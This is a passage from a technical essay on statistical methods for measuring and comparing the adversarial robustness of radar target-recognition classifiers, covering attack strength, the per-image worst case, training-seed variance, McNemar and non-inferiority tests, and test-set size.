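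The minimum on the left covers every allowed change, including $\delta_i$ and no change at all, so it can't exceed the term on the right for any chip. Nobody can try every change to an image with thousands of pixels. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), the standard guidance on testing defences, points out that a few hundred or thousand random samples are enough to estimate average behaviour but not the worst case.

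Most testers use projected gradient descent (PGD), which alters the image in small steps that increase the model's error while keeping the total change within the budget. PGD can fail even when the model is not robust, either because it takes too few steps or because the defence hides the direction in which the error increases (gradient masking).

The resulting bias can be far larger than the sampling error. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four automated attacks into AutoAttack and retested 49 published models. The score was lower than the published one for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 and by more than 30 for eight. One network correctly classified 69.6% of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, under one of the four attacks, but only 26.9% under all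 four together. The binomial interval around the higher score, 68.7% to 70.5%, is a good estimate of accuracy under that one attack but is about 43 points too high for the worst case.

The gap is often much smaller. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) reports that plain PGD typically comes within one point of an ensemble of attacks on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. How far a score is from the worst case depends on the defence and can't be inferred from the number of test images.

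Radar studies tend to rely on a few standard attacks. *ARMOR* defines robustness as accuracy under PGD alone. In *FACTUAL*, Wang and colleagues limit PGD to seven steps and test with the same attacks they used in training. Carlini and colleagues warn that testing with the training attacks is likely to overestimate robustness. On photographs with the same budget of 8/255, attacks can need 100 to 1,000 steps before they stop improving. The 89.6% accuracy that *FACTUAL* reports under PGD may be close to the worst-case accuracy or well above it.

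*SRAW-Attack* offers some evidence that the choice of attack affects robustness estimates on MSTAR. Zhang and colleagues ran five standard attacks on eight networks, and success rates against one network, a ResNet, ranged from 64.5% to 79.1%. PGD, which takes many steps, did best on average, but a single-step attack beat it on three of the eight networks, by five percentage points on ConvNeXt. A multi-step attack should not do worse than a single-step one. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the tester has applied it badly when it does, so the PGD results for those three networks probably overstate their robustness.

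They recommend several checks that reveal a weak attack:

- Doubling the number of steps should not lower accuracy any further.
- A larger budget should lower accuracy, and a very large one should reduce it to random guessing, which is about 10% with ten classes.
- An attack designed for the particular defence should do at least as well as any off-the-shelf attack.

An attack can pass all of these checks and still miss some adversarial examples, but one that fails any of them is too weak to support a claim. Thorough attacks also take less computation than they used to. Doldo and colleagues found that PGD often starts repeating the same cycle of changes when it cannot fool the model. Stopping there gives exactly the same score with up to 96% less computation. Small test sets also reduce the computation needed. Running 1,000 steps from each of ten starting points on 500 image chips takes a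 tenth of the work of one 1,000-step run on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, so a laboratory with few chips can usually run a strong attack.

Even with a strong attack, robust accuracy is an average, which can hide very weak cases. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, deliberately mislabelled 1% of the training images, choosing ones that a small change was likely to push into another class. They then trained a defended network and tried to make it return the original labels. This worked for 91% of the mislabelled images that the network had learned, compared with an ordinary attack success rate of 37% at the same budget. The 91% shows how much worse the weakest cases can be, but it is not a corrected estimate of the average because the images were chosen for their vulnerability.

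### Requiring each chip to survive every attack

Because an opponent can pick whichever attack works, a chip should count as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Suppose that a tester runs attacks A and B on the same 200 chips:

| | Correct under B | Wrong under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct under A | 130 | 30 | 160 |
| Wrong under A | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

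Each attack leaves 80% of the chips correct, but only 130 chips, or 65%, survive both. The Wilson interval for the joint score is 58.2% to 71.3%, while the interval for either attack alone is 73.9% to 85.0%. If $s_{ia}$ is 1 when the model classifies chip *i* correctly under attack *a* and 0 otherwise, the joint score is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\min_{a}s_{ia}.$$

The tester has to take each chip's worst result across all attacks before averaging over chips. If a model scores 80% against each of two attacks, its joint score can be anywhere from 60%, if the attacks succeed on entirely different chips, to 80%, if they succeed on the same ones. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, calls this per-image rule "attack bundling" and gives an extreme example in which each of 100 attacks succeeds on a different one of 100 images, so accuracy is 99% under any single attack but 0% under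 the bundle.

Pixel attacks with the same budget mostly succeed on the same images. Across the 46 models in Croce and Hein's main results, the joint score was never more than 2.2 points below the lowest single-attack score. The rule matters more when the attacks differ in kind. In *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022) trained one version of an MSTAR network against pixel changes and another against simulated reflectors.

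| Trained against | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy with three reflectors | Average | Highest possible joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes | 86.5% | 10.9% | 48.7% | 10.9% |
| Reflectors | 13.4% | 46.3% | 29.9% | 13.4% |

The first version looks clearly better on average, but neither would be much use against an opponent with both options. Reflectors are a different kind of change from PGD, so the low scores with them do not mean that PGD was a weak attack. They belong in the claim only if the opponent could use them.

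The same arithmetic applies to the pooled 94.4% in *FACTUAL*. If the pool contains equally many chips from each of the two attacks, the joint score is between 88.8% and 94.4%. That range is about three times as wide as the binomial interval for 2,425 chips.

### Random restarts

PGD often starts from a random point within the budget, and a chip that survives one start may fail from another. Goodfellow treats *n* restarts as *n* attacks, so the same rule applies and a chip has to survive every start. If a single start fools the model on chip *i* with probability $q_i$, the expected score after *R* starts is

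$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (1-q_i)^R.$$

In a hypothetical test set of 500 chips, the attack never fools the model on 300, always fools it on 100, and fools it on the other 100 in one random start out of five. Robust accuracy averages 76% with a single start. It falls to 62% when a chip counts as robust only if all ten starts fail, close to the 60% that unlimited starts would give. But scores from separate single starts have a standard deviation of only 0.8 points, so a tester who averaged ten of them would report a very stable 76%. Carlini and colleagues cite evidence that at least ten random starts work well.

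Croce and Hein attacked nine models whose defenses had random components, five times each. The standard deviation of the joint score across the five runs was between 0.03 and 0.85 points, but the published scores were biased upward by 6 to 38 points.

### One patch on 500 images is one draw

The attacks described so far compute a separate change for each image. A universal perturbation is a single change that the attacker adds to every image. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023), a survey of remote sensing, lists one designed for SAR classifiers. A physical patch or a set of reflectors on a vehicle is similar, because the attacker cannot rearrange it for each image.

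Suppose that a tester makes one patch and tries it on 500 images, and the model gets 400 right. The interval of 76.3% to 83.3% applies to this patch on new images. But another patch made by the same procedure might work much better or worse, and all 500 results share the one that the tester happened to make. With *D* patches, the variance of the average score is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{patch}}}{D}+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

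If scores differ between patches with a standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{patch}}$ of 8 points, testing one patch leaves an uncertainty of about ±16 points, however many images the tester uses. Testing ten patches on 50 images each would reduce it to about ±6 points with the same number of trials as one patch on 500 images. A tester cannot estimate $\sigma_{\text{patch}}$ from a single patch, or the variation between campaigns from a single campaign.

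The per-chip rule would be too harsh for an opponent who has to fix one patch to a vehicle before the radar flies over, and so cannot switch patches from chip to chip. The rule assumes, as Goodfellow notes, that the attacker can try many attacks on one image and keep the best. If A and B in the earlier table were patches, the relevant score would be 80% rather than 65%. With many patches, the relevant score is the lowest average score under any single patch. The tester should pick that patch on one set of chips and measure it on another, because the lowest of many scores is partly low by luck.

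This also affects the simulated reflectors in *FACTUAL*, because Wang and colleagues compute a new arrangement for every chip. One fixed arrangement would probably fool the model less often as the radar moved around the vehicle. The simulated attack may therefore be stronger than the physical attack it represents, even though the pooling makes the score more lenient.

### Repeated training runs

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as its initial weights and the order of the training images. Developers control these with a number called the seed, and two networks that differ only in their seeds get different scores. Suppose that a developer trains *T* networks by one method, and a tester attacks each of them *R* times on the same *n* independent chips and averages everything. The variance of that average is

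$$\text{Var}(\bar p)=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{image}}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{T}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{image}\times\text{run}}}{nT}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{attack}}}{nTR}.$$

The first term arises because some chips are hard for every network, and the second because some networks are better than others overall. The third covers chips that one network happens to get wrong and another gets right. The last comes from the attack's random starts, if the tester draws them separately for each chip. (If chips of one vehicle are correlated, the terms divided by *n* need the correction for clustering.)

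For one fixed network attacked once, the second term drops out and the other three add up to the binomial variance. The ordinary interval therefore already includes the luck of the attack's starting points. Other claims need more:

| Claim | Networks to train | Variation to include |
|---|---|---|
| This network has a robust accuracy of 80% | One | Test images |
| This training method gives 80% on average | Several | Test images and training runs |
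| A network retrained before delivery will reach 80% | Several | Test images and the full spread between runs |

When a network is retrained, averaging over past runs doesn't shrink the run term, because the customer receives one new network from a single run. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) points out that two networks with the same accuracy can disagree on individual images, so matching scores don't show that a retrained network behaves like an earlier one.

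Many papers train three networks and report the standard deviation of their scores. Suppose the three networks correctly classify 399, 401 and 403 of the same 500 chips under attack. The standard deviation is 0.4 points, and the *t* multiplier for three runs, 4.30, gives an interval for the mean of about one point either way. But the binomial interval for a score of 80% on 500 chips is about 3.5 points either way. If the test set contains too many easy chips, all three scores will be too high, and this error can't be detected from the differences between them.

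Three runs also give a poor estimate of the spread between runs. If scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be from about half to six times the observed one. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026), for example, reports standard deviations of 0.12, 0.37 and 0.38 points for three variants of a method, each trained three times and tested on one fixed set of images. The threefold difference between the smallest and largest could easily be due to chance.

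The best measurements of run-to-run variation come from networks trained on photographs. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times. Clean accuracy averaged 94.42%, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points. Jordan then split the test images in half. The quarter of networks that scored highest on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so the networks were almost equally good and differed mainly in which images they got wrong. On a test set of 500 images, the same effect would produce a standard deviation in accuracy of about 0.7 points between runs.

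*Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports an average robust accuracy of 22.3% under PGD across five runs of adversarial training on a version of CIFAR-100. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) instead used a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no change within the budget alters the network's answer. They trained ten networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and ten on images of the Martian surface that may show frost, and checked 100 images for each.

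| Test | Runs | Test images | Standard deviation between runs | Binomial standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | 60,000 | 10,000 | 0.15 points | 0.23 points |
| CIFAR-100 version, accuracy under PGD | 5 | 10,000 | 0.15 points | 0.42 points |
| Mars frost, proven robustness | 10 | 100 | 4.9–11.8 points | 4.2–5.0 points |
| Handwritten digits, proven robustness | 10 | 100 | up to 28.9 points | 5.0 points |

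The last column is also the largest spread to expect if the networks were equally good and differed only by chance on individual images. Most of the frost results are near that limit. The digit networks are far beyond it, so some really were much more robust than others, although their clean accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.06 points. The choice of budget contributed to the spread. Average proven robustness fell from 82% to 22% as the budget rose from 0.006 to 0.008, so a small difference between networks could change the score a lot. Testing at several budgets would reveal such a steep drop.

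No comparable figure seems to exist for robust accuracy on radar chips, and the results above do not support a reliable guess. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of a language model, found that variation between training runs was about twice the usual sampling error. Jordan also found genuine differences between networks when the test images came from a different source than the training images. A fielded recognition system would face the same mismatch, so seeds may matter more in service than on the standard MSTAR test.

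### Certified accuracy

Some defences come with a certificate, a guarantee that no change up to a stated size can alter the answer for a given image. As Jung and Szyller point out, one counterexample refutes a certificate, whereas a robust accuracy of 80% already allows for failures. Randomised smoothing, a common way to produce certificates, adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most frequent answer. A small change to the image can shift the vote only slightly, so a large majority guarantees that the answer stays the same.

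The guarantee requires the true share of noisy copies that receive the winning answer, which the tester has to estimate. For each image, the tester draws *N* fresh copies, counts how many receive that answer, and computes a one-sided Clopper–Pearson lower limit $\underline{p}$. If the limit is above one half and the noise has standard deviation σ, the certified radius is

$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p}),$$

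where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a distance on the standard bell curve. The radius limits the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Suppose that all of 1,000 copies receive the same answer and the tester accepts a 0.1% risk of error per image. The lower limit is then $0.001^{1/1000}$, or 99.3%. With σ = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the radius is 0.62. Changing every pixel of a 128 × 128 chip by 8/255 amounts to a distance of 4.0, far outside that certificate, so certified accuracy at one budget can't be compared directly with attacked accuracy at another.

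Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as required. If each image has a 0.1% risk of a false certificate, 500 images yield at most half a false certificate on average, which hardly affects the score. Sampling error across images remains. If the tester certifies 300 of 500 images, the Wilson interval is 55.6% to 64.2%, and drawing a million noisy copies of each image would not narrow it. Carlini and colleagues likewise note that proofs of robustness in general cover only the specific images tested. A majority vote alone does not certify anything, so the accuracies under attack in *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* are still upper bounds on robust accuracy.

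Certified accuracy is a lower bound on worst-case robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so together they bracket it if both apply to the same model, images and perturbation budget. For one network trained on handwritten digits, Croce and Hein measured 93.96% under AutoAttack, and its developers had proved a lower bound of 93.32%. The bracket is usually wider. If a tester certifies 60% of 500 chips and the best attack leaves 72% correct, sampling error extends the range for new chips to 55.6–75.8%. Better attacks and tighter proofs can close the 12-point gap between the two measurements, but reducing the roughly four points that sampling error adds at each end takes more independent images.

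## Comparing two defences or picking the best of many

Most robust accuracies are published to support a comparison, such as showing that a new defence beats an old one or that a small network is as robust as the large one it replaces. Separate intervals around the two scores are a poor way to judge this, because both models are tested on the same images and tend to fail on the same ones. Comparing the results image by image removes the error the scores share. Picking the highest of many scores adds an error that ordinary intervals don't include.

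*ARMOR* prunes adversarially trained networks, removing parts of them so that they run quickly on small processors such as those aboard satellites. For one network, pruning removed 79% of the arithmetic and lowered robust accuracy from 75.71% to 74.06% on the 2,425 chips of the standard MSTAR test. The number of correct chips fell by 40, from 1,836 to 1,796. The study concludes that its method preserves robustness, but gives no interval for the loss.

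### Why overlapping intervals prove little

The Wilson intervals for the two scores, 74.0% to 77.4% and 72.3% to 75.8%, overlap. This would not show that the networks are equally robust, even if each network had been tested on its own set of images. Suppose two intervals of equal width just touch, so that the scores are 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors apart. The errors of two independent scores partly cancel, so the standard error of their difference is only 1.41 times that of one score. The gap is then 2.77 standard errors of the difference, and equally robust networks would show a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

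For the two *ARMOR* scores, the calculation for independent samples is

$$z=\frac{0.7571-0.7406}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.7571\times0.2429}{2425}+\dfrac{0.7406\times0.2594}{2425}}}\approx 1.3.$$

Chance alone would produce a gap of at least this size about 19% of the time, so this test finds no clear loss.

But the networks classified the same chips. If a test set happens to contain many hard chips, both scores fall together and the difference between them hardly moves. Miller gives the standard error of the difference in terms of the correlation ρ between the two models' right-or-wrong results:

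$$\text{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2-2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\text{SE}_B}.$$

Each pair consists of the two networks' results for one original chip, though the attacked images differ because the attacker computes a separate change for each network. With a correlation of 0.6 between the paired results, the standard error for the *ARMOR* comparison would fall from 1.25 points to 0.79.

### McNemar's test

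The statistician Quinn McNemar published the standard test for such pairs in 1947. It begins by sorting the chips into four groups:

| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A correct | both correct | $n_A$ |
| A wrong | $n_B$ | both wrong |

The difference between the scores is $(n_A-n_B)/n$, because chips that both models classify correctly add equally to both scores. Only the discordant chips, which one model gets right and the other wrong, can show which model is better.

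If the models are equally accurate, each discordant chip is as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a fair coin. In $n_A+n_B$ tosses, the expected count for A is half the total, with a standard deviation of $\tfrac12\sqrt{n_A+n_B}$. Dividing the excess by the standard deviation gives

$$z=\frac{n_A-\tfrac12(n_A+n_B)}{\tfrac12\sqrt{n_A+n_B}}=\frac{n_A-n_B}{\sqrt{n_A+n_B}}.$$

A value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level.

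With few discordant chips, the bell curve is a poor approximation and the tester can count coin tosses directly. If *s* is the smaller of the two counts and *N* their total, the exact two-sided *p*-value is

$$p=2\sum_{j=0}^{s}\binom{N}{j}\frac{1}{2^N}.$$

*ARMOR* reports that another network became ten times faster "with only 0.25% drop in robustness". On 2,425 chips, that drop is about six chips. If those six were the only discordant ones, *p* would be 2/64, or 3.1%. If only the original network were right on seven chips and only the pruned network on one, *p* would be 7.0%.

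The exact test is conservative, so it misses real differences that a better-calibrated test would find. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated the false positive rates of several versions of the test in 9,595 situations with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5% level, the exact test's rate was never above 3.7%. They prefer the mid-*p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact *p*-value. Its rate never exceeded 5%, and the bell-curve version's never exceeded 5.4%. For the split of seven to one, mid-*p* gives 3.9%. Even with mid-*p*, a six-chip drop is significant only if the two networks disagree on at most eight of 2,425 chips, which is implausible for a network cut down that far.

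Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, nevertheless choose the exact test for checking compressed language models, because it guarantees a limit on the rate of false alarms. They only want to detect losses, so they make the test one-sided, which recovers some of the sensitivity. The choice of test matters mainly when there are few discordant chips. With hundreds, the two-sided versions nearly agree.

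### The interval for a paired difference

A *p*-value does not tell a buyer how large the loss might be. For that, score each chip +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the difference in accuracy, and its standard error is

$$\text{SE}=\frac1n\sqrt{(n_A+n_B)-\frac{(n_A-n_B)^2}{n}}.$$

The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Like the normal interval for a single score, it is unreliable with small counts, and its width is zero if the models never disagree. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* describes simulations in which intervals by Newcombe and Tango did better. Both extend the idea behind the Wilson interval to paired data.

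### Was the loss of 40 chips real?

For *ARMOR*, $n_A-n_B$ is 40, but the study does not report $n_A+n_B$. The loss is significant if $40/\sqrt{n_A+n_B}$ exceeds 1.96, which happens when fewer than about 417 chips, or 17% of the test set, are discordant. The table shows how the result would change with the share of discordant chips.

| Source of the assumed share | Discordant chips | *z* | *p* | 95% interval for the loss |
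|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed language models, median | 292 (12%) | 2.34 | 0.02 | 0.3 to 3.0 points |
| ImageNet models, average | 364 (15%) | 2.10 | 0.04 | 0.1 to 3.2 points |
| Compressed language models, upper quartile | 546 (22.5%) | 1.71 | 0.09 | −0.2 to 3.5 points |
| Unrelated mistakes | 912 (38%) | 1.32 | 0.19 | −0.8 to 4.1 points |

The ImageNet figure comes from Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. They compared 66 photograph classifiers with an average accuracy of 75.6%, almost the same as the unpruned network's robust accuracy. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) reports that, for the same models, the less accurate model of a pair was right where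 the better one was wrong on fewer than 9% of images, and in 76% of pairs on fewer than 5%. The corresponding limit for a significant loss in *ARMOR* is 7.8%.

The language-model figures come from 1,707 comparisons between a model and its compressed version, collected in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026). None of these models faced an attack. A pruned network should agree with its original more than unrelated designs agree with each other. But pruning removed most of this network's arithmetic, and the network was then trained for ten more epochs and tested against a newly computed attack. Each of these changes could alter results on individual chips. The loss in accuracy is probably significant, but the published scores alone are not enough to confirm it.

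A one-sided test, which is reasonable if the tester decides beforehand to look only for losses, raises the limit from 417 to 591 discordant chips, and three of the four rows would then be significant. The study's other results also suggest a loss. It pruned three networks and tested each on MSTAR and on FUSAR-Ship, a public set of radar images of ships. Before any further compression, the pruned version scored lower in all six comparisons. If pruning made no difference and the comparisons were independent, all six would agree in direction about 3% of the time, but they are not independent because the three networks share each test set.

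Publishing one more number would settle the matter. *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data* (Hirji and Fagerland, 2011) shows that a reader can even recover the full table from the two scores and a *p*-value. For example, a reported *p* of 0.03 would mean a *z* of 2.17 and therefore $(40/2.17)^2$, or about 340, discordant chips.

Two models with equal accuracy can also be right on different examples. The network's clean accuracy was 97.57% both before and after pruning, which could mean that no answer changed or that as many answers became correct as became wrong. In Singh's collection, the two models got different questions right in 128 of the 145 comparisons with exactly equal accuracy.

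### The same comparison by vehicle

Pairing removes the effect of chip difficulty that both networks share, but neighbouring chips are still not independent. If pruning damages whatever the network used to recognise tank A51, the network will start misclassifying many chips of A51 together.

Miller's clustered formula handles this by adding up the +1, 0 and −1 scores for each vehicle and measuring how much the totals vary. With ten vehicles, the *t* multiplier of 2.26 replaces 1.96. Even if pruning affects all ten vehicles equally, that change alone lowers the maximum number of discordant chips at which the loss is significant from 417 to about 313, so the loss would no longer be significant at the ImageNet rate of 15%. If the differences also have an intraclass correlation of 0.01 within vehicles, the maximum falls to about 92 chips, or 4% of the test set.

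For example, suppose the net losses for the ten vehicles are 22, 14, 9, 6, 3, 1, 0, −2, −5 and −8 chips, which add up to 40. Pruning lowered accuracy on six vehicles, left it unchanged on one and raised it on three. If we treat the vehicles as having the same number of chips, the standard error of the total is 28.7 chips. The 95% interval then runs from a gain of 25 chips to a loss of 105, or from 1.0 percentage point higher accuracy to 4.3 points lower.

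This interval applies to claims about other vehicles. For claims about new images of the same ten vehicles, the tester can instead cluster by azimuth sector, as with a single score. In either case, McNemar's test compares two particular networks, and retraining both could change the result.

### Testing a claim that compression "preserves" robustness

A developer who compresses a network hopes to find no loss, and an ordinary significance test can easily find none when the test set is small. Singh summarises this problem as "detection is not certification". Suppose that on 50 chips, only the original is right on seven and only the compressed version is right on two. Robust accuracy has fallen by 10 points, yet the exact *p*-value is 0.18. Reporting "no significant loss" would be accurate but very misleading.

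A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The tester first states the largest acceptable loss, called the margin, and then assumes that the real loss is at least that large unless the data show otherwise. If *d* is the new model's score minus the old one's and Δ is the margin, the new model passes when

$$d-1.645\,\text{SE}>-\Delta.$$

The multiplier is 1.645 because the 5% risk lies on one side only. Showing that two models are *equivalent* is stricter. It requires a second test in the other direction, so the whole 90% interval must lie within the margin on both sides.

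Developers seldom set a margin. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed language model was as good as the original, and none had a margin set beforehand. In the larger collection, 69% of comparisons involving older community-made versions were inconclusive, showing neither a loss nor equivalence within 2 points. For newer versions from one vendor, the share was 78%.

*ARMOR* does have a tolerance, since it stops pruning once robust accuracy has dropped by more than 5% of its starting value, which for this network is 3.8 points, or about 92 chips. If this tolerance is used as the margin and chips are independent, the loss of 40 chips passes as long as fewer than about 990 chips are discordant. Even unrelated mistakes would produce only 912, so the result is clear. The pruned network could therefore pass even if it is measurably worse than the original.

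The result depends heavily on the margin. With a margin of 2 points, the network would fail however many chips were discordant, because a net loss of 40 requires at least 40 discordant chips and the network could pass with at most 27. The result also depends on clustering. In the invented example above, the one-sided limit is a loss of 93 chips, so the network would narrowly fail even at *ARMOR*'s own tolerance.

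Another version of the same network, pruned for speed on a smaller processor, scores 70.76%. It classifies 120 fewer chips correctly than the unpruned network, which puts it outside the tolerance before any allowance for sampling error. This may be because the procedure checks the tolerance during pruning, on what *ARMOR* calls a small evaluation dataset, and then compresses the network further.

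Hong and colleagues' phone-sensor data show how far a small test can mislead. They asked whether a model with 10 decision trees was at most 3.6 points worse than one with 100. A pilot test on three people estimated the loss at 1.5 points, despite hundreds of measurements per person. The final test on 25 people estimated it at 7.2 points, with a clustered 95% interval from 4.7 to 9.7. Ignoring clustering narrowed the interval to 6.4 to 8.0. The small model failed under both analyses because both intervals were entirely above 3.6 points.

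### The best of twenty

So far the two models were fixed in advance. If a laboratory instead tries 20 defences on 500 images and reports only the best score, that score will tend to be too high, even though each individual measurement is unbiased. If all 20 defences have a true robust accuracy of 75%, each score has a standard error of 1.94 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best score will average about 78.6%, which is 3.6 points too high.

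The winner's ordinary 95% interval doesn't correct this. About 40% of the time, it will lie entirely above the true value of 75%.

The bias is smaller if the defences tend to fail on the same images, because an easy test set then raises all their scores together and the scores differ less by chance. If the results of any two defences have correlation ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ compared with independent results. At 15% discordance and accuracies near 75%, ρ is about 0.6. The table gives the expected excess in percentage points for equally good defences with a true accuracy of 75%.

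| Defences tried | 500 images, unrelated mistakes | 500 images, ρ = 0.6 | 2,425 images, ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 1.4 |

Developers often try more defences than they report. Each setting of the training budget, each saved version of a network and each repeated run counts as a separate try if the developer looked at its test score before choosing. *ARMOR* applies four pruning objectives to three networks and produces several candidates each time. It highlights one pruned network that reaches 77.61%, "even better than the unpruned version". That is a gain of 46 chips, or 1.9 points. Picking the best of 20 equally good candidates would account for about one point of that gain. The ten extra epochs of adversarial training may have contributed too, so the gain is weak evidence that pruning itself improves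 robustness.

### Corrections and a final test

Corrections for multiple comparisons address one part of this problem, the risk of declaring a difference where none exists. If a tester compares 20 equally good defences with a baseline at the 5% level, one comparison will be significant on average. Under the Bonferroni method, the tester runs each test at the 0.25% level instead, which raises the required *z* from 1.96 to 3.02. Comparing all 20 with each other takes 190 tests and raises the required *z* to about 3.65. Holm's method gives the same protection with less loss of sensitivity. The tester compares the smallest *p*-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, and stops at the first that is not significant.

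A tester who checked all twelve combinations of network and pruning objective in *ARMOR* for a loss would need a *z* of 2.87, so the 40-chip loss would be significant only with fewer than about 195 discordant chips. However, when the aim is to show that nothing was lost, this correction for multiple comparisons favours the developer, because it makes losses harder to detect. A non-inferiority test avoids this problem because the correction makes the test harder to pass.

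None of these corrections removes the upward bias in the winner's score. To remove it, the laboratory needs to score the winner on images that played no part in the choice. It can pick the best defence on 250 of its 500 images and report the score on the other 250. The reported score is then free of selection bias, but its interval is wider, about 5.4 points either way instead of 3.8. The laboratory can use the second set of images only once, because if it dislikes the result and tries another defence, those images become part of the selection.

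A random split into two halves would not work well on radar chips, because there are so many near-duplicates that a defence that was lucky on one half would probably be lucky on the other. Splitting by azimuth sector reduces this problem. Splitting by vehicle reduces it further, but in the standard MSTAR test it would also leave each half without some vehicle types.

### Decades of research on one test set

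A research field can make the same selection unintentionally. Researchers have tested recognition methods on MSTAR since the 1990s, building on the ideas that scored well and rarely publishing those that did worse. Suppose 100 methods all had a true clean accuracy of 99% and made unrelated mistakes. On 2,425 test chips, the best score would be about half a percentage point above 99%, which is as large as many of the leads that papers report.

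In theory the damage could be much worse. Mania and colleagues explain that if researchers choose *k* models without looking at the test results, the largest error grows slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{\log k/n}$. If each new model depends on earlier test scores, the error can grow as $\sqrt{k/n}$. This can happen if researchers try many random models, keep those that happen to score above average and let them vote, because the combined model fits only chance patterns in the test set.

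Evidence from large image benchmarks is reassuring. A team including Benjamin Recht and Ludwig Schmidt, two of Mania's co-authors, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original procedures. According to Mania and colleagues, accuracy generally fell on the new images, but models that did better on the old test also did better on the new one. If years of test reuse had mainly selected lucky models, the newer models should have lost their lead. A new test set for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, also showed no overfitting.

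Mania and colleagues attribute part of this to the similarity between models. If a new model agrees with an old one on most images, it has few chances to score higher by luck. They also cite two other explanations. Researchers usually check only whether a model beats the previous best, which reveals little about the test set, and having many classes makes the test set's random quirks harder to exploit.

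Similarity between models probably limits overfitting to small test sets too, since radar researchers also borrow each other's networks and training methods. But these sets lack the protection of ImageNet's size. Mania and colleagues calculated that a researcher could test 257,397 models chosen in advance on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and still have a 95% chance that every score was within one percentage point of the true accuracy. A single model of the same accuracy, tested on 2,425 independent images, would score more than a point away from its true accuracy about a quarter of the time. Both error formulas give values ten times as large for 500 images as for 50,000. MSTAR chips are also clustered, which makes the effective number of images even smaller.

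Nobody seems to have repeated the ImageNet experiment for MSTAR, and a faithful repeat would need the same vehicles in the same condition as in the 1990s. The public T72 chips that the standard test leaves out would allow a partial check. A researcher could retrain a series of published defences, attack them on those chips and see whether the newer defences still outperform the older ones. Accuracy would probably fall for all of them because the tanks are different, so the informative result would be how the defences rank.

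## Choosing how many images, vehicles and sites to test

A tester who is still planning a collection can decide how much uncertainty to accept, then work out how many images, vehicles and sites that requires. The planning has five steps:

1. State the claim, including the attack, the perturbation budget, and the vehicles, sites and sensors it covers.
2. Choose the smallest difference that would change a decision.
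3. Choose the error rates. The chance of a false alarm is usually 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a difference of the chosen size if it exists, and planners usually aim for 80%.
4. Estimate the intraclass correlation from a pilot test.
5. Calculate how many independent images the claim needs, and convert that number into vehicles and sites.

Testers often start with the number of images instead. *System Comparison Procedures for Automatic Target Recognition Systems* (Catlin, 1997) describes how the US Air Force's Wright Laboratory evaluated the recognition system it was developing in the MSTAR programme. The evaluators wanted to detect differences of 3 percentage points, but they picked about 300 images before calculating confidence intervals. With 300 images and an accuracy near 70%, the interval for a single system already extends more than 5 points either way.

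### Precision and zero-failure tests

Suppose for now that the images are independent. To estimate an accuracy *p* to within *d* either way, the tester solves the normal interval for *n*:

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}.$$

At a robust accuracy of 80%, this gives 246 images for a margin of ±5 points and 1,537 for ±2 points. If the likely score is unknown, the worst case is *p* = 50%, which requires 385 images for ±5 points. Estimating a separate score for each of ten vehicle types to within 5 points requires 2,460 images at 80% accuracy. The standard MSTAR test has 2,425, so it would be about the right size if its images were independent.

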